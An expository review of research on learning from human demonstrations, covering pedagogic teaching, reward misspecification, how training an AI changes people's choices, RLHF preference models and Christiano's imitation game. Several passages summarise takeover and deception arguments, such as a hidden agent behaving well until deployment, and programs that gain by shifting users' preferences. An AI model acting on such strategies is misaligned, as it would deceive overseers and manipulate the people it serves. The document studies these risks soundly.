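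A larger study, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022), used simulated robot arms that arranged three blocks in 35 ways. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, and the blue one is farther away. A naive teacher moves the blue block next to the red one whether the goal is "blue close to red" or "all three close together". A pedagogic teacher shows the first goal by moving the red block to the blue one, away from the green. It learned to do this by getting an extra reward when it could infer its own goal from its demonstration. When two goals were easy to confuse, 64% of the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 9% of the pedagogic teacher's.

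The learner had to infer the goal of each demonstration and learn to reach it. The last two columns show its accuracy at inferring goals multiplied by its success at reaching them.

| Teacher and learner | Inferred the goal (100 demonstrations per goal) | Reached the goal (100 per goal) | Combined (100 per goal) | Combined (1,000 per goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
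| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the best pairing scored four times as high as the worst. With 1,000, the gap was small, so teaching and pragmatic learning matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations in total, far more than most people would give.

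The pragmatic learner did much better than the literal one even with a naive teacher. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because "pragmatic" means something different here. This learner practiced inferring its own goals from its own movements, which made it better at inferring anyone's goals from their movements. It did not assume that the teacher was trying to teach, so it could not be wrong about that.

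The teachers were also designed to suit the learners. Both used the same rule to infer a goal from a movement, and the pedagogic teacher had trained on that rule. The teacher told the learner whether each guess was right, and the learner trained only on demonstrations whose goal it had guessed correctly. Human teachers would differ from the learner's model in all the ways that caused problems in the tile experiment. The study is good evidence that clear demonstrations help a learner that interprets them correctly, but it can't show how well such a learner would learn from people.

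When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues added behavioral cloning to the best pairing's training, the learner still reached 52.5% of the goals but inferred only 2.3% of them correctly. The learner inferred goals from how probable each movement was under its own policy, and cloning distorted those probabilities.

### How much a wrong model matters

Teaching is one of many ways people depart from a learner's model of them. Several studies examine how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is slightly inaccurate.

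Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person, however, whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Under a further condition, the error has a limit:

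$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $D$ is the average difference between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act. The number $c$ comes from the condition, which roughly requires that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again. Halving $D$ halves the limit.

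Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from ideal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved. This result is reassuring, but the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the players had no reason to teach.

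Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank all behavior in opposite orders. They instead use a measure from 0 to 1 that is zero only when the rankings agree. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about how actions affect the world, the error can be 0.5 or more, which means the inferred reward has almost nothing in common with the person's actual one.

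In that analysis, however, a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are does no harm if the learner knows exactly how the person would act in every situation. With only a few demonstrations, the estimate matters, as it did in the tests of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

These worst cases rule out a guarantee but don't show that large errors are common. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) looked at typical cases by simulating people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated these people as rational but noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was often enough to do much better.

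When the learner had the right model, most of the biases made people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever speed they preferred, which revealed almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate in such short-sighted ways on purpose. These demonstrations would also be adapted, and a learner that modeled them as ordinary driving could be badly wrong about the driver's preferences.

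A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly judge the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's choice as evidence for the opposite of what they want. People who adapt to a robot's body create the same risk. If someone slows down because a headset warns them about the robot's speed limit, a learner that treats fast movements as available may infer that the person likes to move slowly.

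Milli and Dragan suggest that it may be better to make robots easier to teach than to make them more pragmatic. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study of this approach, in which people guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee. The robot was supposed to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. In one condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed how it thought it should move. In the third, it explained which part of the task it didn't understand, and people were told to focus their demonstration on that part alone. Such instructions give the learner a reason to expect a particular kind of teaching, so it doesn't have to guess whether the person is teaching at all.

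## How training an AI changes the people who train it

In the colored-tile experiment, the researchers decided which colors were safe, and participants chose only how to show this. Outside such games, people who train a machine also decide what to teach it. They may hold themselves to a stricter standard than usual because they want the machine to follow it. Most of the evidence for this comes from bargaining experiments at Washington University in St. Louis.

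### Rejecting unfair offers to train an AI

The experiments use the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, here $10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down small ones. *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* cites earlier research in which proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected offers of around 20% about half the time.

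In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The researchers presented half of the offers as coming from an AI and half as coming from other people. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". They told the other 103 nothing about training.

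People who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than people who were not. The difference, estimated from the test results, was about 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the variation within each group. The groups did not differ significantly on fair offers. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made little difference.

These participants may have acted only out of self-interest, since they expected to face the AI again in a session with bonuses three times as high. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told 127 people that they would face the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would face it, and told another 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group, by about 0.62 and 0.69 standard deviations. The difference between the two training groups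 was not significant. Both also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4.

The researchers conclude that people want AI to be fair to others as well as to themselves. They add that people may also have trained an AI well for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If all six amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average, out of an expected bonus of 17.5 cents. WashU's press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, puts the cost at "a few bucks", but that fits the dollars in the game better than the money people took home. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept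 more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so a larger bonus might have shrunk the effect.

The AI in these experiments was also going to make offers, not respond to them. It could learn from a rejection that a low offer fails, so the rejection was closer to a penalty than to an action to copy.

### When the AI takes over the person's own role

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman, Ho and Kool later studied an AI that would act as the responder, as the participants themselves had. They told some participants that the AI would respond to proposals those participants would make in a follow-up session, and told others that it would respond to other people's proposals.

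Accepting a low offer earns a person money and teaches the AI to accept low offers, which the person can exploit when making offers to it later. People in three experiments still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. This agrees with *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, in which people who did better on a test of reflective thinking accepted more offers.

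However, someone could think carefully and still want an AI that refuses bad deals. The choice shows that people weren't maximizing their earnings, but it is weaker evidence that they weren't thinking. Kool told WashU that participants may not have felt strongly about making AI ethical, and the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### After the training stops

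*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In all five, people rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* describes a version that removed a webcam icon to test whether people were being fair because they felt watched. The effect remained, although participants still knew that a machine would learn from their choices.

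The researchers also invited people back two or three days later to play again, and told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit.

The first session took only about five minutes, which is a short time to form a habit. People may instead have remembered the limit they had set and wanted to be consistent. The two explanations make different predictions about how long the change lasts and whether it spreads to other games. In either case, someone who has already trained a machine may no longer give developers good data on how people act when they aren't training one.

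### A different game with a different result

The closest test by another group uses the *dictator game*, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, had 161 students in Frankfurt each make 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with a partner. One option, which the researchers call selfish, always gave the chooser at least as much as the other option did. As everybody knew from the start, an algorithm then learned from the 30 choices and made another one for real money.

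The groups differed in whom the algorithm's choice would affect. The table's last column covers only choices where one option was better for the chooser and the other for the partner.

| What participants knew about the algorithm's choice | Selfish option, all choices | Selfish option, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|
| It affected only their own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| It also affected a future pair of strangers | 71.1% | 68.3% |
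| The same, and they would earn half of what their counterpart in the future pair got | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of earning half of the other future player's share instead | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| It affected only their own pair, but with a 50% chance that the two would swap payoffs | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Learning that strangers would be affected did not make people less selfish. They became clearly less selfish only when they could end up with the worse share themselves. Self-interest explains part of that change, because a person who may receive either share should care about both. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that self-interest alone would raise the weight people put on the other player's payoff by 0.1. The weight rose by 0.29 when the chooser got less than the other player, and by 0.16 when the chooser got more.

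The result doesn't necessarily contradict the ultimatum experiments, where people made sacrifices to train an AI for strangers, because every group in Frankfurt was training an algorithm. The experiment therefore can't show whether training in itself makes people fairer, only that adding strangers made no detectable further difference. With 34 people in each of the first two groups, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 7 points less selfish to 9 points more. The ultimatum game also lets responders punish whoever made an unfair offer, which a dictator can't do.

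A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), varied how much each person's choices mattered to the algorithm. People were more selfish when the algorithm also learned from 99 others, or even from one other, than when it learned from them alone. Among people who were their algorithm's only trainer, those whose algorithm made decisions for another pair were about as generous as those whose algorithm made decisions for themselves. The researchers therefore attribute the extra selfishness to a weaker sense of responsibility, not to the change in earnings.

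In large-scale data collection, someone whose recordings are a tiny part of a million hours of video has little reason to feel responsible for what the robot learns. Small experiments, in which people's own choices seem to matter, may therefore overestimate how hard people would try to set a good example at work.

### Copying what people do or what they think is right

If people act differently when they train an AI, a developer has to decide which behavior to copy. Treiman gave Government Technology the example of self-driving cars. People who knew they were training one might drive extra carefully, and the car would learn to stop at every yellow light. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often go through short yellow lights, stopping could be more dangerous than going through, presumably because the driver behind doesn't expect it.

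Ordinary behavior is also better evidence of what people want for themselves. Suppose an AI will respond to offers on somebody's behalf. In a common model of fairness, which Klockmann and colleagues use in a slightly different form, accepting an offer of $x$ dollars out of 10 is worth

$$x - a\,\big((10 - x) - x\big)$$

to a responder who gets the smaller share. Here $a$ is how much the person minds each dollar by which the other player does better. Since rejecting is worth nothing, the person should reject whenever $a$ is greater than $x/(10 - 2x)$. That threshold is 0.33 for an offer of $2, 0.75 for $3 and 2 for $4.

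Suppose the person normally accepts $2, but rejects everything below $4 when training an AI. The normal choices imply an $a$ of at most 0.33, and the training choices imply at least 0.75. An inverse reinforcement learning program that treated the training choices as the person's real preferences would turn down $3 on their behalf, leaving them with nothing when they would have accepted the offer themselves. The pragmatic learners in the previous section would not solve this, because they assume that a teacher is trying to reveal their real preferences, while this person is showing the AI a standard that they don't normally apply.

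Machines should copy exemplary behavior, the argument goes, because people often do things they disapprove of. A driver in a hurry may run a red light and regret it, and a machine that learns from the recording will run red lights even when nobody is in a hurry. A machine can also repeat a fault far more often than the person who taught it. Klockmann and colleagues note that most people are not ideal models of ethical behavior, even if they have learned egalitarian principles. Someone who considers how a machine will treat other people may show it a better rule than the one they follow out of habit.

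Klockmann and colleagues' own experiment offers some support for this. People made fairer choices when they didn't know which of the two shares they would get. The researchers compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. But people changed their choices only when they risked a personal loss. The researchers recommend giving machines explicit ethical rules rather than relying on what people do.

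Each kind of behavior suits a different use. A self-driving car needs recordings of ordinary driving to predict what other cars will do at a yellow light, but it can learn how to drive from more careful people. If those people demonstrate in real traffic, they also have to deal with the driver behind them, so they are less likely to drive so carefully that it becomes dangerous. An AI that buys or bargains for someone should start from what that person actually accepts. Developers need to know which kind of behavior a recording contains, and hiding the purpose from workers is a poor way to get ordinary behavior.

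### People who train an AI for their own ends

Some people will use their influence over a machine to make it worse. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. No experimenter had asked users to train it, but, as Treiman and colleagues recount, they deliberately taught it racist, sexist and anti-Semitic language, and Microsoft had to shut down its account within 16 hours.

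In laboratory experiments, people passed up chances to profit from how they trained an AI. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have taught it to accept low offers, but didn't. In Frankfurt, the group that stood to earn more from a selfish algorithm was not significantly more selfish than the other group (73.0% compared with 71.1%), though it decided faster (9.9 seconds compared with 11.9). The sums were small, and the participants had no grudge or ideology to act on and no job to protect.

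People can train an AI to serve their own interests without malice. Treiman told Government Technology about swiping quickly past certain videos so that a social media app would stop recommending them. Treiman and colleagues also worry that doctors might train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses. None of their experiments tested this, but such training would be harder to detect than what happened to Tay, because the doctors might believe they were setting a good example.

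### Training people to fit the learner's assumptions

Developers can also change how people behave so that a particular program learns better from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with people who compared examples of behavior instead of giving demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees two examples and says which is better, and a program infers a reward from many such choices.

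Most programs make the same noisy-choice assumption as inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that people add up the reward in each example and prefer example 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two totals. An alternative, the *regret* model, replaces the totals with how far each example falls short of the best possible decisions.

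The two models can make opposite predictions about the same pair of clips. The researchers used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the vehicle is ten moves from the goal. In clip A it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal, for −3. The adding-up model predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer A. But after clip B the vehicle can still finish with 40 points, the most possible, while after clip A it can finish with only 35. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer B more than 99% of the time. If they do, a program based on the adding-up model may infer that they dislike coins.

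Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the point values, so that they knew the true reward and could check what the program inferred from the choices. They then tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other:

- They displayed each clip's total or its regret next to the clip. This requires knowing the reward already, so it is only a test of whether people can be influenced.
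- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. Some people then made their choices in a different game with a different reward.
- They changed the question. In place of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Method | Intended model | People (method / control) | Choices fitted the model better | Program learned a better reward |
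|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Adding up | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Adding up | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Adding up | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Adding up | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

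In another version of the game, where tunnels led to random places, new questions did not significantly move people towards the intended model. One question moved people towards an unintended model.

People clearly can learn to choose in the way a program expects, but the evidence that this helps the program learn a better reward is weaker. The researchers judged the last column by comparing curves, without a statistical test, and most of the groups were very small. In the second game, the program learned a better reward from people trained to use regret, even though their choices fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired these participants.

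It may often be easier to change the program than to train people. In the second game, the regret model fit untrained people better than the adding-up model fit trained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that no model predicts people's behavior perfectly, and that a developer may have good reasons to use a less realistic one, such as faster computation.

They also stress that their methods change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. In the experiment this was true by design, because the points defined what was good. Outside the experiment, people have no list of points to go by. Someone who learns to judge only immediate outcomes may leave out something they care about, and the program would then fit their answers well but not what they want.

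### Learners that make people easier to predict

A learning program might also change people's behavior without its developers intending it. Suppose a program has to predict whether someone will turn left or right, and the person does each half the time, at random. No program can be right more than half the time on average. But if the program's own suggestions lead the person to turn left 90% of the time, it can be right 90% of the time by always predicting left. Under the penalty used in behavioral cloning, the lowest possible average penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.33, entirely because the person has become more predictable.

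Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call it *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a program's future data caused by its own behavior. A program that learns once from a fixed set of recordings cannot gain this way, because it cannot alter them. A program can gain this way when its outputs influence the people whose behavior it will later predict, as when an app recommends articles and then learns from what people click.

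The researchers built a simple test in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. They set the program to count only the current round, so it should always defect. A program that cooperates has found a way to gain points by changing its own future conditions, even though its settings were supposed to prevent that.

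Simple learning methods passed this test almost every time. The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A program that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one, so it was more likely to be copied. With large populations, cooperation often spread. Q-learning, another common method, failed even without this copying. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, because it wrongly assigned the reward for its previous action to its current one.

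Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service trained to predict which article each reader will click. When the service puts a topic at the top of the page, the reader's interest in it grows, and readers who don't like the top article use the service less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

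One possible remedy is to keep moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that any benefit from the changes it causes goes to another program. This largely solved the problem in the simple test but did not work in the simulated news service.

All of the readers were simulated, and the researchers programmed them to change in response to recommendations. The study shows that a new training method can make a program exploit such an effect even when its stated goal stays the same, but it does not show that any real recommendation system has done so. Experiments with people give some support to the assumption that recommendations change readers. Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that seeing a fake news story makes people judge it more accurate.

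Krueger and colleagues want people to remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence, so they prefer a program with no incentive to influence people's preferences over one with an incentive to keep those preferences fixed.

People may also change their behavior because they believe a machine can predict them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, in which a person can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds a guaranteed reward, and the contents of the second depend on which choice an AI has predicted. Because the AI has already made its prediction, taking both boxes always pays more. The researchers told participants nothing about how reliable the AI was. Some still gave up the guaranteed reward, as though their choice could affect what the AI had predicted.

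## Christiano's proposal that people act so that an AI can imitate them

Krueger and colleagues worried about programs that make people easier to predict without anybody intending it. Christiano has proposed that people do something similar on purpose, by carrying out a task in a way that an AI can imitate. He meant this to fix a simpler safety plan, in which the AI copies what people would do anyway.

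### The safety case for a copycat

The simpler plan is the "copycat" that Christiano describes on Arbital. A person is never in an AI's situation, so Christiano imagines the user steering the AI by remote control, which gives both the same possible outputs. The user may still see things that the AI doesn't, in which case the AI has to predict the user's behavior from its own sensor readings. The hidden-block experiment showed how serious this problem can be.

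Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, add to their basic case for such a copycat by answering six arguments that a very capable imitator would cause human extinction anyway:

- In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the program that made these decisions would have accuracy as its goal, and control over humanity helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the computation around it, so it would not model them as affecting the outside world.
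- In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a program that can simulate a person planning must contain a planner, which could plan a takeover. The reply is that a planner only produces a plan. Something else has to give it a goal and carry out the result, and imitating people doesn't require anything to do that for a takeover.
- In 2016 Christiano himself suggested that a predictor might take an odd theory seriously, in which its data come from intelligent beings who reproduce human behavior until a crucial moment and then insert a harmful "mistake". The reply is that a theory without the beings explains the same data more simply.
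- In 2019 David Krueger argued that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so the program may learn the simpler one. The reply is that the best possible way to achieve X would include taking over the world to make sure, and nobody in the training data does that.
- In 2022 the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text model that treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. The reply is that the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of the author wouldn't either.
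- In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a hidden agent that behaves well until deployment and then pursues its own goal. The reply is that during the training of an imitator, such an agent would do nothing except approve the imitation, so further training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

Cohen and Hutter concede that the last reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Their reply to Krueger works best for a learner that has finished learning. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the same plan, one participant suggested that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learns the limits that people put on their own planning. The network could then be dangerous until it learns those limits.

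The basic argument also has a gap. Although no human has ever gained total control over humanity, no one has had the means to, so the training data don't show what people would do with a powerful AI's abilities. Cohen and Hutter's claim that very few people would accept human extinction, even if they had such control, is better supported.

### Why the closest copy can be useless

Christiano thinks the copycat is more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed, because machines cannot match people exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can fail just as the person does.

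Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and stacks the blocks slowly the rest of the time. We could measure how closely it imitates the person by the chance that both do the same thing on a given attempt. They match only when both fail, so this chance is $0.05\,q$, which is highest when the robot always fails.

Another measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the robot's behavior from the person's:

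$$D = q \ln \frac{q}{0.05} + (1 - q) \ln \frac{1 - q}{0}$$

The zero is there because the person never stacks slowly. A robot that always fails has a divergence of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If the robot has any chance of succeeding slowly, the divergence is infinite.

A third measure, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the differences in probability over everything that either of them might do. It gives a tie:

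| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person | Divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 1 |

Christiano adds, correctly, that always failing makes the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the person, but other robots are equally hard to distinguish. A perfect judge who sees one attempt and must say whether the person or the robot made it will be right 97.5% of the time with either of the first two robots.

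Behavioral cloning uses the divergence in the opposite direction, from the person to the robot. This divergence is infinite whatever this robot does, because it can't stack the blocks in 3 seconds. If the policy could give fast stacking some tiny fixed probability, the divergence would be finite. It would be lowest when the policy put all its remaining probability on failing, because slow successes never appear in the recordings.

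The participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* who reviewed this argument was not convinced. They thought a good approximation of the best possible predictor would learn every human ability it could, and would fail only with too little data or a poor approximation. This doesn't answer the example, because the robot is too slow to stack the blocks in 3 seconds even if it predicts the person perfectly. The objection is stronger for a program that writes text, since any program can output any word.

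The infinite penalty that rules out slow stacking would also make a copycat safe, because it rules out everything the person never does. Developers of leading language models rely on a version of this penalty, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). They train the model by reinforcement learning but penalize it for diverging from an earlier model that only predicts text. The penalty is less reliable when the earlier model is a learned approximation of a person, because it then forbids only what that model has learned the person would never do.

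*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* recommends a "pessimistic" imitator instead, which follows the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do" and asks a person for help when it is unsure. A penalty based on a sufficiently cautious imitator is at least as strict as one based on the person. But the most cautious imitator possible gives every action a probability of zero, so the program can't do anything without help.

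The blocks example shows that strictness alone is not enough, because the person never demonstrates the behavior the designer wants. Christiano writes that the most obvious response is to give up direct imitation. The robot could instead infer the person's goal and pursue it, or maximize a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. But he would like to avoid some of the dangers of maximizing, so he also looked for a way to fix imitation.

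### Meeting halfway

His solution, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to change the behavior that the AI has to copy. It is a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI that will do the task, and Eva is another AI that acts as a judge. A round goes like this:

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which is Hugh's and which is Arthur's.
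3. Hugh adjusts how he works. He always has to do the task, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.
4. Arthur adjusts as well. It has no description of the task and only tries to make Eva mistake it for Hugh.

They play until Eva can't tell Hugh from Arthur, Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

In the block-stacking example, Eva soon notices that only Hugh finishes in 3 seconds, so Hugh starts taking 10. If he now stacks the blocks slowly in 95% of his attempts and still fails in the other 5%, Arthur can copy him exactly, and Eva can only guess which of them is which. A robot that always fails is now a poor imitation, because Hugh usually succeeds.

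Even a partial change can help. Suppose Hugh stacks slowly in 20% of his attempts, stacks quickly in 75% and fails in 5%. Arthur can only stack slowly or fail, so it minimizes the divergence by doing these in the same four-to-one ratio as Hugh. It then succeeds 80% of the time, whereas the best imitation never succeeded before Hugh changed. Eva could still recognize Hugh whenever he stacked quickly, so he would have an incentive to slow down completely.

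The game extends *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces, say, pictures of faces, and another tries to tell them from real photographs. In this game, however, Hugh, who provides the real examples, cooperates with the imitator.

### What Hugh and Arthur can both do

Christiano calls the most that Arthur can learn in this way the *intersection* of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. A task is in the intersection if both can do it so that Eva can't tell which of them did it. It is outside if Eva can sort all the ways of doing the task into two groups, "Hugh" and "Arthur", so that neither of them can do the task in any of the ways in the other's group.

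The intersection of what Hugh and Arthur can do may be much more limited than what either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can move, but the intersection includes no way to move. Stacking blocks is in the intersection because Hugh can work at Arthur's speed.

Christiano expects the method to be safe mainly because only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Arthur and Eva try to do well in the guessing game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot itself works to increase the person's reward. Eva provides a second safeguard. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva would attribute any catastrophic action she could recognize to Arthur, and Arthur will therefore avoid such actions. The system can also reject any action that Eva thinks probably came from Arthur.

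Playing the game for every decision would take far too much human work, so in Christiano's plan for everyday use, Arthur normally just acts. Occasionally, at random or when another program flags a possible mistake, the system pauses before carrying out Arthur's action. Hugh studies the situation without seeing what Arthur chose, consults Eva and other AI assistants, and produces an action that he hopes Eva will mistake for Arthur's. Eva then compares the two actions and guesses which is Arthur's. If Eva is right, it gains a point and Arthur loses one. If Eva is wrong, it loses a point and Arthur gains one. Arthur has to choose every action as though this check were going to happen.

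### Apprenticeship learning and the uncollectable star

The game has a close relative in robotics. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. For any way of driving $\pi$, they add up how much of each feature it encounters, counting later moments for less:

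$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of features at moment $t$, $\gamma$ is slightly below one, and $\mu_E$ is the same total for the expert. The algorithm first looks for the weights $w$ under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats these two steps until no weights give the expert a margin of more than $\epsilon$.

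The algorithm may never find the expert's real reward, but it doesn't have to. Mixing the policies it has found gives totals within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. If the true weights $w^*$ have a length of at most one, the difference in reward is then at most

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w^* \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \le \epsilon$$

One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the learned policy drove in recognizably the same style every time, whether the driving was good or bad. In the "nice" style, the person and the policy both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The person never hit another car, and the policy almost never did. In the "nasty" style, the person tried to hit as many cars as possible and was colliding 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the policy.

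Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* matches this algorithm to the game. The expert is Hugh, the reinforcement learning step is Arthur, and the step that looks for weights is Eva, since weights that favor the expert over every policy so far can be used to tell the expert from those policies. But Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can do as well as the expert on any reward built from the features, while Christiano is interested in what happens when it can't.

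Christiano gives the example of a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star that the machine can't learn to collect. Eva may then settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A machine that trains to satisfy this rule will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score without collecting stars. Under his proposal, the person finds out Eva's rule, stops collecting stars and keeps playing for a high score. Eva then has to find another rule, the process repeats, and the machine learns to score points in a way that it can manage.

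### What the proposal needs to work

Eva has to be able to tell success from failure. If a badly stacked pile looked fine to Eva, Arthur could pass for Hugh without doing the task. Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly equal in skill. Christiano notes that generative adversarial networks have had the same requirement in practice.

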